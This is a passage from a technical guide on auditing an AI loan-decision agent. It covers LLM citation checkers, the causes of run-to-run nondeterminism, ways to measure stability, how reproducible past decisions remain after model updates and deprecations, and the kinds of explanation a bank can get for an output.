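Most of the figures above depend on a model that judges whether a source supports a statement, because people cannot read tens of thousands of such pairs. On ordinary cases, these judges agree with people fairly well. An early version of *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) reports 88% agreement between its judge and a consensus of three physicians. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), physicians and a GPT-5.5 judge agreed on 91.3% of 300 cited claims. They differed mainly over small inferences, such as concluding that a patient needs no dose adjustment because a kidney value is well above the stated limit. Physicians accepted 82% of these inferences, and the judge accepted 68%. Hirsch and colleagues' judge also had to name the type of error, and it matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

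Agreement on a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Agnoli and colleagues compared their checker with human coders on 100 statements and found 81% agreement. They estimated, after correction, that 56.7% of statements were supported, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%, so the data are compatible with either a minority or a clear majority.

Checkers miss many more errors when the cited source is almost right. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) altered real legal citations by replacing the cited case or changing only the page number. On court opinions, 14 model configurations caught nearly all citations to an unrelated case but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. They tended to accept a wrong page because it covered the same topic. Asking them to verify the exact page caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

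When few citations are wrong, even a moderate false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of wrong page numbers in citations to court opinions and wrongly flagged 13.1% of valid citations. If 50 out of 1,000 citations pointed to the wrong page, it would catch about 30 of them and flag about 124 valid citations, so only about one flag in five would be justified. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports a similar imbalance for errors inserted into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. A GPT-5 agent reached 84.4% recall but an F1 of 55.0%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its flags were false alarms.

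The bank should therefore use exact comparison wherever it can. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation occurs in the cited section, recalculate 118,000 divided by 100,000, and compare a policy's effective dates with the date of the decision. A model can sort the remaining statements for human review, but the bank should first measure the model's error rates on the bank's own documents. That test should include planted errors, such as citations to a neighbouring section of the right policy. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the statements the model passed.

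## Measure whether the output is stable across repeated runs

The agent's reasons for refusing the loan had a support rate of 4 out of 4, but that figure describes a single run. In another run, the agent might word the policy search differently, find version 7 and refer the application instead of refusing it, so the bank has to repeat the run under the same configuration and compare the results. This comparison measures only repeatability, because a stable answer can still be wrong.

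### Why the same request can get different answers

The most familiar cause of variation between runs is sampling, the random choice of tokens at temperatures above zero. Some providers accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random picks. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the sampling. The model's arithmetic can also vary between runs.

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A model's score for each token depends on many such sums. If "refuse" and "refer" have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, which changes the output even at temperature zero.

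Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes the varying order to batch size. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds the numbers. An identical batch gives an identical result, but users cannot control how busy the server is, so the same request can end up in batches of different sizes. Many engineers assume instead that the order varies because processor cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but the paper rejects this explanation for the calculations that produce a language model's tokens.

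To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the lab replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

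This fix, called batch invariance, makes the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one graphics processor, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the fix. Improving one calculation reduced that to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the standard time. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured a slowdown of 18% on a different set-up. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the slowdown as substantial and suggests it may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic processing for debugging and verification.

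Output can also vary because servers often save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests that sent requests one at a time to keep batches from varying. Answers still changed when the server reused saved work, but they repeated token for token when reuse was switched off. An agent's tools can vary too. When Suzuki rebuilt one common type of search index from identical data, the results changed for 3 of 33 queries, so the bank's policy search could return different documents even if the agent wrote the same query.

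The bank can apply these fixes to a model on its own computers but not to a hosted one, where it may not be able to switch sampling off. Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud platform. Of the 14 combinations, eight rejected a temperature of zero and four accepted the setting but ignored it. Setting a seed may not help either. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports a small test in which a hosted model reproduced none of four answers from identical requests with the same seed, while a server the experimenters controlled reproduced all 34. The hosting service may have discarded the seed without notice.

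### Eight runs of the loan application

Before repeating a run, the bank has to decide whether the tools should query live data. If they do, a new entry in the accounts could legitimately change the answer. Running the agent on a frozen copy of the accounts and the policy library isolates the variation that comes from the agent itself. *Replayable Financial Agents* warns that recorded tool responses are not enough, because the agent may make a request that was not recorded. If the tools can change data, the bank also has to reset the copy after each run.

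Suppose the bank runs the application eight times on a frozen copy and gets seven refusals and one referral. The simplest measure is the share of runs that gave the commonest answer:

*A* = maxᵧ *n*ᵧ / *N* = 7 / 8 = 87.5%

where *n*ᵧ is the number of runs with answer *y* and *N* is the number of runs. A stricter measure, for a set of cases *Q*, is the share of cases in which all runs agree:

*U* = (1 / |*Q*|) Σ 1{all runs of case *q* agree}

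The loan counts as 0 here, exactly as it would if the runs had split four to four. The bank could also calculate how often two runs agree. Eight runs form 28 pairs, and 21 of those pairs are two refusals, so the figure is 75%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* instead measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails:

*C* = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of successful runs. Only the referral was right under version 7, so *p* is 1/8 and *C* is 56%. The same eight runs are therefore 87.5%, 75%, 56% or 0% stable, and a vendor's figure means little without the formula and the number of runs.

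The first two formulas also work for paths if the bank counts identical paths instead of identical answers, but the bank then has to decide what makes two paths identical. Suppose all eight runs fetched the accounts and then searched the policy library. Four runs searched for "minimum cover ratio" and three for "debt service requirement", and all seven found version 6. The eighth searched for "current lending thresholds" and found version 7.

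| What the bank compares | Runs that match the commonest | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Tool names, in order | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Tool names and search terms | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Policy version retrieved | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |

Comparing only the tool names used in each run doesn't show what caused the referral. Comparing the search terms does, but it also flags three runs in which different wording didn't change the result. Comparing the policy versions identifies only the run that led to the referral, which is another reason to log the version.

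Averages can also hide a changed path. In DFAH-Bench, Khatchadourian ran one model eight times on each of 100 cases, and average agreement was 99.625% for both decisions and paths. In one case, all eight decisions were to repair a record automatically, but one run never called the tool that applies the repair. In another, the paths were identical but one decision differed. These differences cancelled out when Khatchadourian subtracted one average from the other, so the bank should keep the results for each case as well as the averages.

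### How many runs are enough

More runs give more opportunities to see a difference. If an agent refuses an application with probability 0.9 and refers it with probability 0.1, independently on each run, the probability that all *k* runs agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

*Replayable Financial Agents* calculates that all runs would agree in 73% of cases with three runs per case, and in 43% with eight. A vendor that tested three runs per case would therefore report a much higher share of unanimous cases than one that tested eight, even if both sold the same agent.

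A series of identical answers also proves less than it may seem to. If the agent deviates from its usual answer with probability *d*, the chance of seeing no deviation in *n* runs is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. To exclude a deviation rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5% when *d* is 0.05:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The bank therefore needs 59 identical runs. The same calculation gives the limits for other numbers of runs:

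| Identical runs | Deviation rate excluded with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 63% |
| 5 | above 45% |
| 8 | above 31% |
| 59 | above 5% |
| 299 | above 1% |

One deviation in eight runs is not very informative either. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is 0.3% to 53%, so referral could be rare or could occur in about half of all runs.

These calculations assume that runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. For every prompt, one model in Suzuki's test gave the same label in all five runs on each of two days, but a few labels differed between the days. A test on one afternoon would have missed this. The bank should spread its runs over several days, covering busy and quiet hours, and reach the model by the same route as in production.

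Running every application 59 times would be expensive, so the bank could run a large random sample of applications a few times each to estimate how many are unstable, and reserve the 59 runs for borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) supports this approach, as it found that numerical variation hardly affects tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. For the loan agent, the borderline cases are probably applications with a cover ratio close to 1.10 or 1.25, and those for which the search returns several similar policies.

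### Decisions repeat more often than paths

*Replayable Financial Agents*, first published in January 2026, compares repeated runs on invented financial cases. The current version covers 2,957 runs and leaves out a third task with inconsistent data, along with a pooled correlation and projected figures from earlier versions. Its best-known result comes from one set-up, in which Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 faulty data records three times each. All three decisions matched for 84% of the records, but the sequence of tool names matched for only 26%. The requests used the provider's default temperature, so the result does not show how the model behaves at temperature zero.

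One of the records contained a negative trade price. All three runs quarantined it, but only the first also called the tool that alerts a person. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, changed its decision in three cases even though it called the same tools in the same order every time. A bank that checked only decisions or only tool names would have missed one of these problems.

In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times on each of 100 cases for DFAH-Bench. This time the log included the arguments and results of tool calls. Excluding cases with an invalid record left 570 of the 600 runs.

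| Share of runs that match the commonest | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Full path, with arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Even when all three decisions agreed, the full path varied in about two thirds of cases. Other papers sometimes quote only the middle row, so a figure of 67–69% for this study refers to tool names, not full paths.

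The 94–95% here and the 84% in the January paper come from different measures, so they do not show that newer models are more stable. In the older runs of Claude Sonnet 4, decisions were unanimous on 84% of cases and sequences on 26%. DFAH-Bench also reanalyses those runs with its own measure, and reports 94.7% agreement for decisions and 67.3% for sequences.

Paths can be very stable when the task leaves the agent little choice. In another part of DFAH-Bench, two small models on a local computer had to use the same four tools for every case. Over eight runs per case, the decision, the final text and the full path repeated exactly in all 99 cases with valid records. The bank could similarly reduce variation by having ordinary software write the policy search instead of the agent.

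### Hosted models and test scores also vary

Suzuki tested commercial models on documents about blood glucose meters. For each of 70 prompts, the model had to decide whether a document met a requirement, answer with a label such as "Satisfied", and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent every prompt five times a day on two days. Twelve of the 14 combinations of model and route changed at least one label. Within a single day, the number of prompts with a changed label ranged from 0 to 18.

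The quoted evidence varied more than the labels. Claude Opus 5.5, through its developer's service, changed its label on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23. It answered one prompt "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. For one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the results also depended on which service ran it. It changed its label on four prompts through its developer's service and on none through Amazon's cloud, although the version and settings were the same. The difference in labels could be chance, but the differences in cited passages and full text were too large to be explained that way. A validation report that names only the model therefore may not describe the system the bank uses.

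Deviations can also be rare. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, sent 32 invented financial cases to Claude Opus 5 in 960 total runs, and only one run differed from the usual answer for its case. That run turned a clear credit approval into a referral and gave a plausible reason, a single late payment. A reader of that explanation could not have known that the same application was normally approved. Han treats the result as a counterexample, not as an estimate of a rate. The difference between this result and Suzuki's is a good reason for the bank to test its own cases.

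Some systems return a choice with a probability instead of written reasons. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), five hosted models of this kind repeated their choice in 96% to 100% of 50 pairs of requests. But the probabilities changed by 0.007 to 0.039 on average, depending on the model, and by up to 0.111. If the bank referred every application with a "refuse" probability below 0.80, one that scored 0.78 today could score 0.82 tomorrow and be refused.

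Accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of variation. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that one model scored 88.30%, 87.98% and 88.14% in three runs, but did not give the same answer in all three runs on 24 of the 1,273 questions.

An agent's score on longer tasks can vary a lot between runs. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged financial research agent seven times on 18 questions and graded the answers against 149 criteria. The agent met between 105 and 123 of them. Between consecutive runs, 15 to 28 criteria switched between pass and fail, and the cost changed by up to 17%. The grading model probably caused few of the switches, since its three votes on each criterion disagreed in only 12 of 1,043 gradings.

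This drift makes it easy to mistake luck for an improvement. Galeone and colleagues used an automated process to revise the agent's instructions. The process accepted one change because the agent then met seven more criteria than before, but two consecutive runs of the unchanged agent had also differed by seven. After another accepted change, the score on the 18 questions had risen by 14 percentage points, but on nine new questions the gain was 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.3 to 7.2. A separate set of changes, which included a cheaper model for reading documents, cut the cost on the new questions to 34% of the original, a much larger difference than drift could explain. Before the bank approves a new prompt for its lending agent, it should run the old one several times and require a gain larger than the differences between those runs.

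### An agent can look stable because it treats every case alike

Han also arranged copies of a small model in chains, where later copies read the reports of earlier ones and the last gave the verdict. With five agents in the chain, an average of 75% of runs matched the most common verdict for their case. With forty, the figure rose to 87.5%. This was not clearly an improvement, because the longer chain escalated all eight money-laundering cases, while a single agent had cleared some and escalated others.

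To detect this, the bank can measure how varied the agent's answers are across different cases. Han uses

*D* = −Σ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ / ln *L*

where *q*ᵢ is the share of cases whose commonest answer is *i*, and *L* is the number of possible answers. An answer that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. The lending agent has three possible answers: refuse, refer and approve. If it refuses every application, *D* is 0. If it refuses half and refers half, *D* is 0.63, and if it gives each answer equally often, *D* is 1. In Han's test, the average over four kinds of financial decision fell from 0.324 with one agent to 0.086 with forty. A low value is not a fault in itself, because a batch of applications may all deserve refusal, so the bank should compare it with the mix of answers its policy requires for the same test cases.

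### Which differences matter

Many changed paths are harmless. If the lending agent searches the policy before it fetches the accounts, it still has the same information. Khatchadourian sorted 122 groups of older runs in which the decision stayed the same but the path changed. In 17 groups only the order of the tools differed, in 58 the agent called some tool a different number of times, and in 47 it used different tools. Those 47 deserve attention first, since 36 of them involved a tool that controls or carries out an action, such as alerting a person. But tool names alone aren't enough to tell whether a change is harmless, because a second call to the same search tool could retrieve a different policy.

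The wording of an explanation can usually vary too, as long as its content stays the same. If one run gave low cash flow as the principal reason for refusing an applicant and another gave a short credit history, the difference would matter in the United States, where the lender has to state the actual reasons.

Some researchers think that variation is valuable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic processing in general. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is more moderate, noting that a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be of little use and that an agent that follows a rigid path may adapt less well. It also argues that the need for reliability grows with autonomy, because a person who reviews every output can catch an odd suggestion before it has an effect. The study ran 15 models five times per task and found that consistency had improved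 little over two years of releases, so organisations that give agents more autonomy cannot count on newer models to be much more consistent.

Suzuki replies that in regulated work a recorded judgment concerns one individual case, so consistency on average is not enough. This is convincing for lending, where the applicant gets only one decision. But a deterministic system can also hide how close a decision was. When Suzuki moved a fully deterministic system to a different model of graphics processor, 30 of 650 labels changed although the prompts were identical. Each machine gave the same labels on every run, but those 30 labels depended on which machine was used.

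Disagreement between runs is therefore useful information, and the bank could run each application three times and send it to an underwriter if the decisions differ. This would catch only some unstable cases. If an application ends in refusal with probability 7/8 and in referral with probability 1/8, the chance that three runs disagree is

1 − (0.875³ + 0.125³) = 33%

In the other two thirds of attempts, the bank would see three matching answers, nearly always refusals. The check also triples the cost of running the agent, so it makes most sense for applications near a threshold. For other applications, the bank's tests could require the decision, the policy version and any actions to stay the same, but allow the order of lookups and the phrasing to vary.

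### Test reworded inputs separately

An agent that always gives the same output for the same input may still treat two applicants differently because they describe the same facts in different words, such as "annual debt service" and "yearly loan repayments". *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the related example of a bank whose disclosures depend on how a customer phrases a question, which could breach the bank's duties.

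Rewording needs its own test, and that test has to allow for ordinary variation. Suppose the agent refuses an application in 90% of runs with the original wording and in 50% with the new wording, and otherwise refers it. One run of each will disagree with probability

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50%

If a prompt produces one answer in 90% of runs and another in the remaining 10%, two runs with the same wording disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A tester who compared one run of the original wording with one run of a new wording, and blamed every difference on the change in wording, would overstate its effect.

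*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) avoids this mistake by repeating every wording of a question 30 times. It put 15 questions about bird flu to each model, each in its original form and five variants, for 5,400 answers in all. The repeats make it possible to separate the variation within a wording from the difference between wordings.

Khatchadourian applied the same principle to two models that checked a banking agent's proposed actions. The test changed the layout of the data in each request but not the content. Once the changes that occurred when requests were simply repeated were subtracted, the new layout changed one model's decisions 8.33 percentage points more often than the other's. This matters for the loan agent because a software update could reorder the fields in the accounts record without anyone regarding it as a change to the agent.

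*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures the effect of rewording by dividing an agent's accuracy on five paraphrases of each task by its accuracy on the original. Models differed considerably on this measure, and many handled failing tools better than rephrased instructions. The bank should first have someone confirm that each paraphrase states the same facts, then compare decisions case by case, because accuracy can stay the same while individual results change.

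## Reconstruct a past output after the model has changed

Suppose the loan applicant complains in August about the refusal of 10 January, and by then the bank has moved its agent to a newer model. The bank can read the January record to find out what happened, or run the application again to see whether it gets the same refusal.

The record and the register of policy versions are enough to establish that the refusal was wrong. Nobody needs the old model for that.

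The bank restores the accounts and the policy library, including both policy versions, as they stood on 10 January, then runs the application eight times. The new model words its search differently from the old one, finds version 7 every time and refers the application to an underwriter. That is the right answer under the policy in force, so the new model is better. But the rerun does not reproduce the refusal, and the new model's explanation, that 1.18 lies between 1.10 and 1.25, is not the reason the bank gave in January.

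A single rerun would have been much weaker evidence, because the old model also referred this application once in eight runs. The confidence interval for its underlying referral rate reached 53%. Even at that rate, the probability of eight referrals in a row would be only 0.53⁸, or 0.6%, so the change of model is the more likely explanation.

### Current and historical reproducibility

Han distinguishes two properties that a single "reproducibility" score would mix up. Current reproducibility concerns whether today's system gives a stable answer when someone repeats a case. Historical reproducibility concerns whether today's system gives the answer that the organisation recorded at the time. For a set of cases *C*, the second can be measured as

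*R* = (1 / |*C*|) Σ 1{*ŷ*(*c*, now) = *ŷ*(*c*, then)}

where *ŷ* is the commonest answer to case *c* at each date. In August, the loan agent's current agreement is 8 out of 8, but this case adds 0 to *R*. The opposite can also happen. If an agent refuses an application in five of eight runs in January and again in August, its current agreement is only 62.5%, but the case counts as recovered.

A stricter version of the historical measure requires both the verdict and the relevant steps to match. If the new model had refused the loan because it found 1.25 in an old leaflet, the bank would have reproduced the verdict but not the steps that led to it.

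Han's theory predicts that historical reproducibility drops when something relevant to the case changes and nobody preserved the earlier version. An update yesterday may have made last week's decision impossible to reproduce, even if a two-year-old decision still can be. The bank should therefore check old cases after each change to the model, prompt or tools, not just once a year.

### Four releases of Claude Opus in 185 days

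To measure the effect of updates, Han gave 32 invented cases to four dated releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The cases were split evenly among credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio rebalancing. Each release handled every case three times, with the same instructions and policies. Han used the first release's most common verdict on each case as the historical record.

The second release recovered all 32 verdicts (a score of 1.000). The score then fell to 0.906 (29 of 32). The third and fourth releases changed different cases, so a bank could not have used a stable overall score to identify which old decisions to review. Every changed verdict moved towards a more cautious action, such as from buying to holding. Some of the new verdicts may be improvements, since the study only measured whether the old verdicts were recovered.

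Thirty-two cases are too few to estimate how often updates change decisions. If they were a random sample, three changed cases would be compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 2% to 25%. They are not a random sample of any bank's work, and Han presents the study as evidence of a mechanism. Three runs per case is also a small number, but Claude Opus 5's answers were almost perfectly consistent across runs, so chance is unlikely to explain all the changes. A release may change the model's ability, its behaviour and the provider's servers at the same time, and the study's design cannot separate these effects.

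The newest model, Claude Opus 5, also lacked one of the controls that a rerun needs. When Han requested a temperature of zero, the model returned an error stating that the setting was deprecated. The provider had never let users set a seed. To find out how much these controls matter, Han ran the same cases five times each on Llama 3.2, a small open model, on a local computer. One set-up used a single agent and the other a chain of ten. The table gives the average share of runs that matched the most common verdict for their case.

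| Controls sent with each request | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| A temperature of zero and a changing seed | 100% | 100% |
| A changing seed but no temperature | 91.2% | 79.4% |
| Neither | 83.1% | 74.4% |

At temperature zero, the local model repeated every verdict across 320 runs, even though the seed changed. A dated release of Claude Haiku 4.5, a hosted model, departed from its usual verdict in one of 320 runs at the same temperature. One deviation is not enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that a fixed version name and a temperature of zero do not guarantee the same verdict.

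### A refreshed credit model that cannot recover old decisions

In another study, Han ruled out the randomness of language models as an explanation for these failures by using logistic regression, a fixed formula that weights a few facts about an applicant and turns the total into a probability, here that the applicant will repay badly. The data were real applications for credit lines secured on a home, from a public dataset of the credit-scoring company FICO. The policy was to approve applications with a probability below 0.45, refer those from 0.45 to below 0.55, and deny those at 0.55 or above.

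Han fitted the first version to 5,808 records and a refreshed version to 7,745, with the same five variables, code and thresholds, and compared them on 1,937 other applications. The two versions ranked borrowers almost equally well. The probability of ranking a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one was 0.7901 for the first version and 0.7899 for the second. But 23 of the 1,937 decisions changed, so historical reproducibility was 98.81%.

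The decision on case 2270 changed when the model was refreshed. The first version scored it 0.5580 and denied it, and the refreshed version scored it 0.5488 and referred it. Each version repeated its own score and decision in all ten runs, so both were reproducible, but the original denial could not be recovered by running the new version.

A decision changes when the score crosses a threshold, which requires it to move further than its distance from the nearest one:

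|*p*₂ − *p*₁| > *d*

The score for case 2270 started 0.0080 from a threshold and moved by 0.0092. All 23 changed cases had started within 0.0161 of a threshold, and their scores had moved no further than a typical applicant's. Han also tried all 39 permissible pairs of thresholds on a grid with steps of 0.05. At least 14 decisions changed with every pair, so the choice of thresholds was not responsible either.

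The 1.2% of changed decisions is specific to this dataset and this refresh, but the same thing can happen in any system that turns a score into a decision, because some cases will fall near its thresholds. A bank that compared only the overall accuracy of the two versions would have approved the refresh without noticing the changed decisions. If it had stored each applicant's score with the decision, it could have predicted which decisions were likely to change.

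### How long providers keep old models available

A bank can rerun a decision on a hosted model only while the provider still serves that model. In its *Model deprecations* policy, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to the model fail with an error. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly one year after the date in the model's name. On 23 November 2026, it gave notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. If the bank's agent used Opus 4.5 to refuse a loan on 10 January, the bank would have 12 days to rerun the case. Amazon's cloud platform and one of Google's set their own retirement dates for the same models.

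Providers can remove settings separately from models. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, so a request that includes them fails with any model. The log of the loan refusal records a temperature of 0.2, so an exact copy of that request would fail under the new interface, even if the original model were still available and accepted the setting under an older version. The log should therefore include the interface version too.

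In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The model behind an old refusal should therefore still exist, but the bank has no right to use it. Anthropic explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

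OpenAI promises longer notice, at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. Preview models may be retired with about two weeks' notice. The bank should check the date for its own model, because OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that they would shut down on 14 January 2027. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. OpenAI also scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026, so a bank that kept its lending instructions only there needed its own copy.

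Google's Gemini developer service answers requests for some retired models with a newer model, which is riskier for reconstruction. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August 2026, and since 8 October requests for it have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's notices, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to 3.8 Flash since 1 December. A bank that requested the old model by its exact name could get an answer and believe it had rerun the old decision. Google's separate cloud platform typically returns an error message for retired models, which would be more useful to the bank.

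### Ways to keep a rerun possible

A log of changes does not by itself make old behaviour repeatable. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) describes a credit system in which the model stays fixed but agents may revise their own instructions and tool logic, with every revision tested and logged. Reviewers can use the log to check each revision, but the same set-up can still behave differently if the provider changes a hosted model. Repeatable behaviour also requires fixed versions and settings, recorded tool responses and regular runs of fixed test prompts. This is engineering advice, not an experimental result, because Akhtyamov tested the design in a simulation without a language model.

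Pinning a version means requesting a dated model instead of a general name that the provider can switch to another model. Pinning is free and prevents unexpected model changes, which are common. OpenAI's *Changelog* warns that the model behind the name "chat-latest" will change regularly, and Google moved "gemini-flash-latest" to a different model in January 2026 and again in May. Pinning only helps until the provider retires the model, and the provider's server software can still change.

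The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so the bank can keep its own copy indefinitely. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB and one with 235 billion takes 470 GB, so storage is not the main obstacle. The bank also has to preserve the software and a compatible machine, because a different graphics processor can change the answers, as it did in Suzuki's test. The bank may have to accept a less capable model and the work of running it. But no provider can withdraw the model or its settings, so this is the strongest choice for decisions that people may challenge years later.

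Frozen tool responses keep changes in the accounts or the policy library from affecting a rerun. But a file of recorded responses fails when the agent makes a request that isn't in it, which is more likely with a new model. The file would have had no result for the search in the August rerun, so a dated copy of the whole library is the better choice.

Han recommends archiving an "executable evidence bundle" containing the model in a form that still runs, what the tools returned, the temperature and seed, the messages between agents, and the policy thresholds in force. The bank normally can't get a runnable copy of a hosted model, so it can archive only the other items.

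Fixed test prompts help to detect a model change that the provider did not announce, although they do not restore the old model. The bank runs the same set every week and compares the answers with a baseline that allows for ordinary variation between runs. If the answers shift between 3 and 10 March, the bank knows which decisions came before the change and which may have come after it.

The choice of prompts matters more than one might think. If an update changes 1.2% of decisions, as in the credit study, the chance that 32 randomly chosen cases include none of them is

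(1 − 23/1,937)³² = 68%

The bank would need 251 random cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. Since every changed decision in that study started close to a threshold, the bank would probably detect a change sooner with a smaller set of applications whose cover ratios are just above and below 1.10 and 1.25. The set should still include some ordinary cases, because an update might affect something other than borderline judgements.

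### Signs that a rerun is not a reconstruction

Some failures produce an error, but the more dangerous ones produce a plausible answer.

| Sign | Likely cause | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider returns a "not found" error | It has retired the model | Use the record and any stored test results |
| The provider rejects the temperature | It has withdrawn the setting | Try an older interface version, if one is still available |
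| The returned model name or the price differs from the one expected | The provider has redirected the request | Disregard the result as evidence about the old output |
| Test prompts get different answers although the bank changed nothing | The model, the server or a tool has changed | Narrow down the date and review borderline decisions made since |
| Reruns agree with one another but contradict the record | The present system differs from the old one, or the old output was unusual | Rely on the record for what happened |
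| The verdict matches but the retrieved documents differ | The system reached the same verdict by another route | Do not use the rerun to explain the original decision |

When requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to another model, the customer pays the other model's rate. This price is a useful clue because the log may not show the substitution, and the invoice is a second record that the agent's own software did not write.

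### Whether a complete record makes reruns unnecessary

There is a good case for relying on records alone, because the bank controls its records while the provider controls the model. Han notes that a bank can save inputs, outputs and messages between agents without anyone's permission. The record was also enough to settle the main questions about the loan, whereas a careless reader of the August rerun would have thought the agent had never made a mistake. Han's study relies on records too. It supplies the original requests and responses for inspection because, according to its replication instructions, nobody can repeat the hosted runs identically.

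How much a record must contain can be stated exactly. If *B* is the record, *T* the relevant steps and *Y* the output, Han proves that a reviewer can reconstruct the steps only if

*H*(*B*) ≥ *H*(*T* | *Y*)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the eight runs of the loan application, seven ended in refusal, four after one search query and three after another. Someone who knows only that the agent refused the loan faces 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the query, and a single logged field removes it. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a huge log without the search query also meets it.

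Even a perfect record covers only the input the agent received. Suppose the applicant suspects that the denial depended on the postcode. The log can show that the model received the postcode, but not what it would have done with a different one. To find out, the bank has to change the postcode and run the same model again. Han ran this kind of test on the preserved credit model, making three separate changes to the facts of case 2270. Each change on its own turned the denial into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons. Han could not have confirmed this with the refreshed model, because it referred the case even with the original facts.

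When the rule is explicit, some of these questions can be answered from the record. For example, anyone can work out without the agent that a cash flow of 125,000 would have met the minimum in version 6 of the policy. But this calculation doesn't show whether the model would have found version 6 or followed it.

The reply is convincing for questions about influence, which matter most when someone alleges discrimination or the law requires the actual reasons for a refusal. For most other complaints, a good record is enough and is more reliable than a rerun on a changed system. The bank should therefore keep a full record of every output and run its what-if tests while the model is still available. It could vary the postcode and other sensitive details on a sample of applications before the agent goes live, repeat the tests when it receives notice that the model will be retired, and store the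 results with the version they describe.

These tests cannot cover every question a future applicant might raise. If the bank cannot accept that gap for loan refusals, Han advises running the model locally or delegating less to it, for instance by having the agent recommend a refusal and an underwriter make the decision.

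## Explain the output and test the explanation

The record of the loan refusal shows which facts and documents the agent received, but not which of them the decision depended on. An explanation is supposed to identify those, and the bank can get such an explanation in five ways.

| Kind of explanation | What the reader gets | What it requires | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | The rule itself | A problem that a short rule or scorecard can handle | Decisions based on a few well-defined facts |
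| Feature attribution | A number for each input's share in the score | Many queries to the model | Scores calculated from a table of data |
| Counterfactual | A change that would have altered the result | Reruns with altered inputs | Telling applicants what they could change |
| Written reasoning | The model's own account, in words | A model that writes out its steps | Finding points to check in an agent's work |
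| Study of internal workings | Signals inside the model that go with an output | The model's weights and specialist staff | Research, and disputes over a model the bank runs itself |

### Models simple enough to read

A scorecard that adds up points, or a short list of if-then rules, needs no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues that organisations should prefer such models wherever a decision can seriously affect someone.

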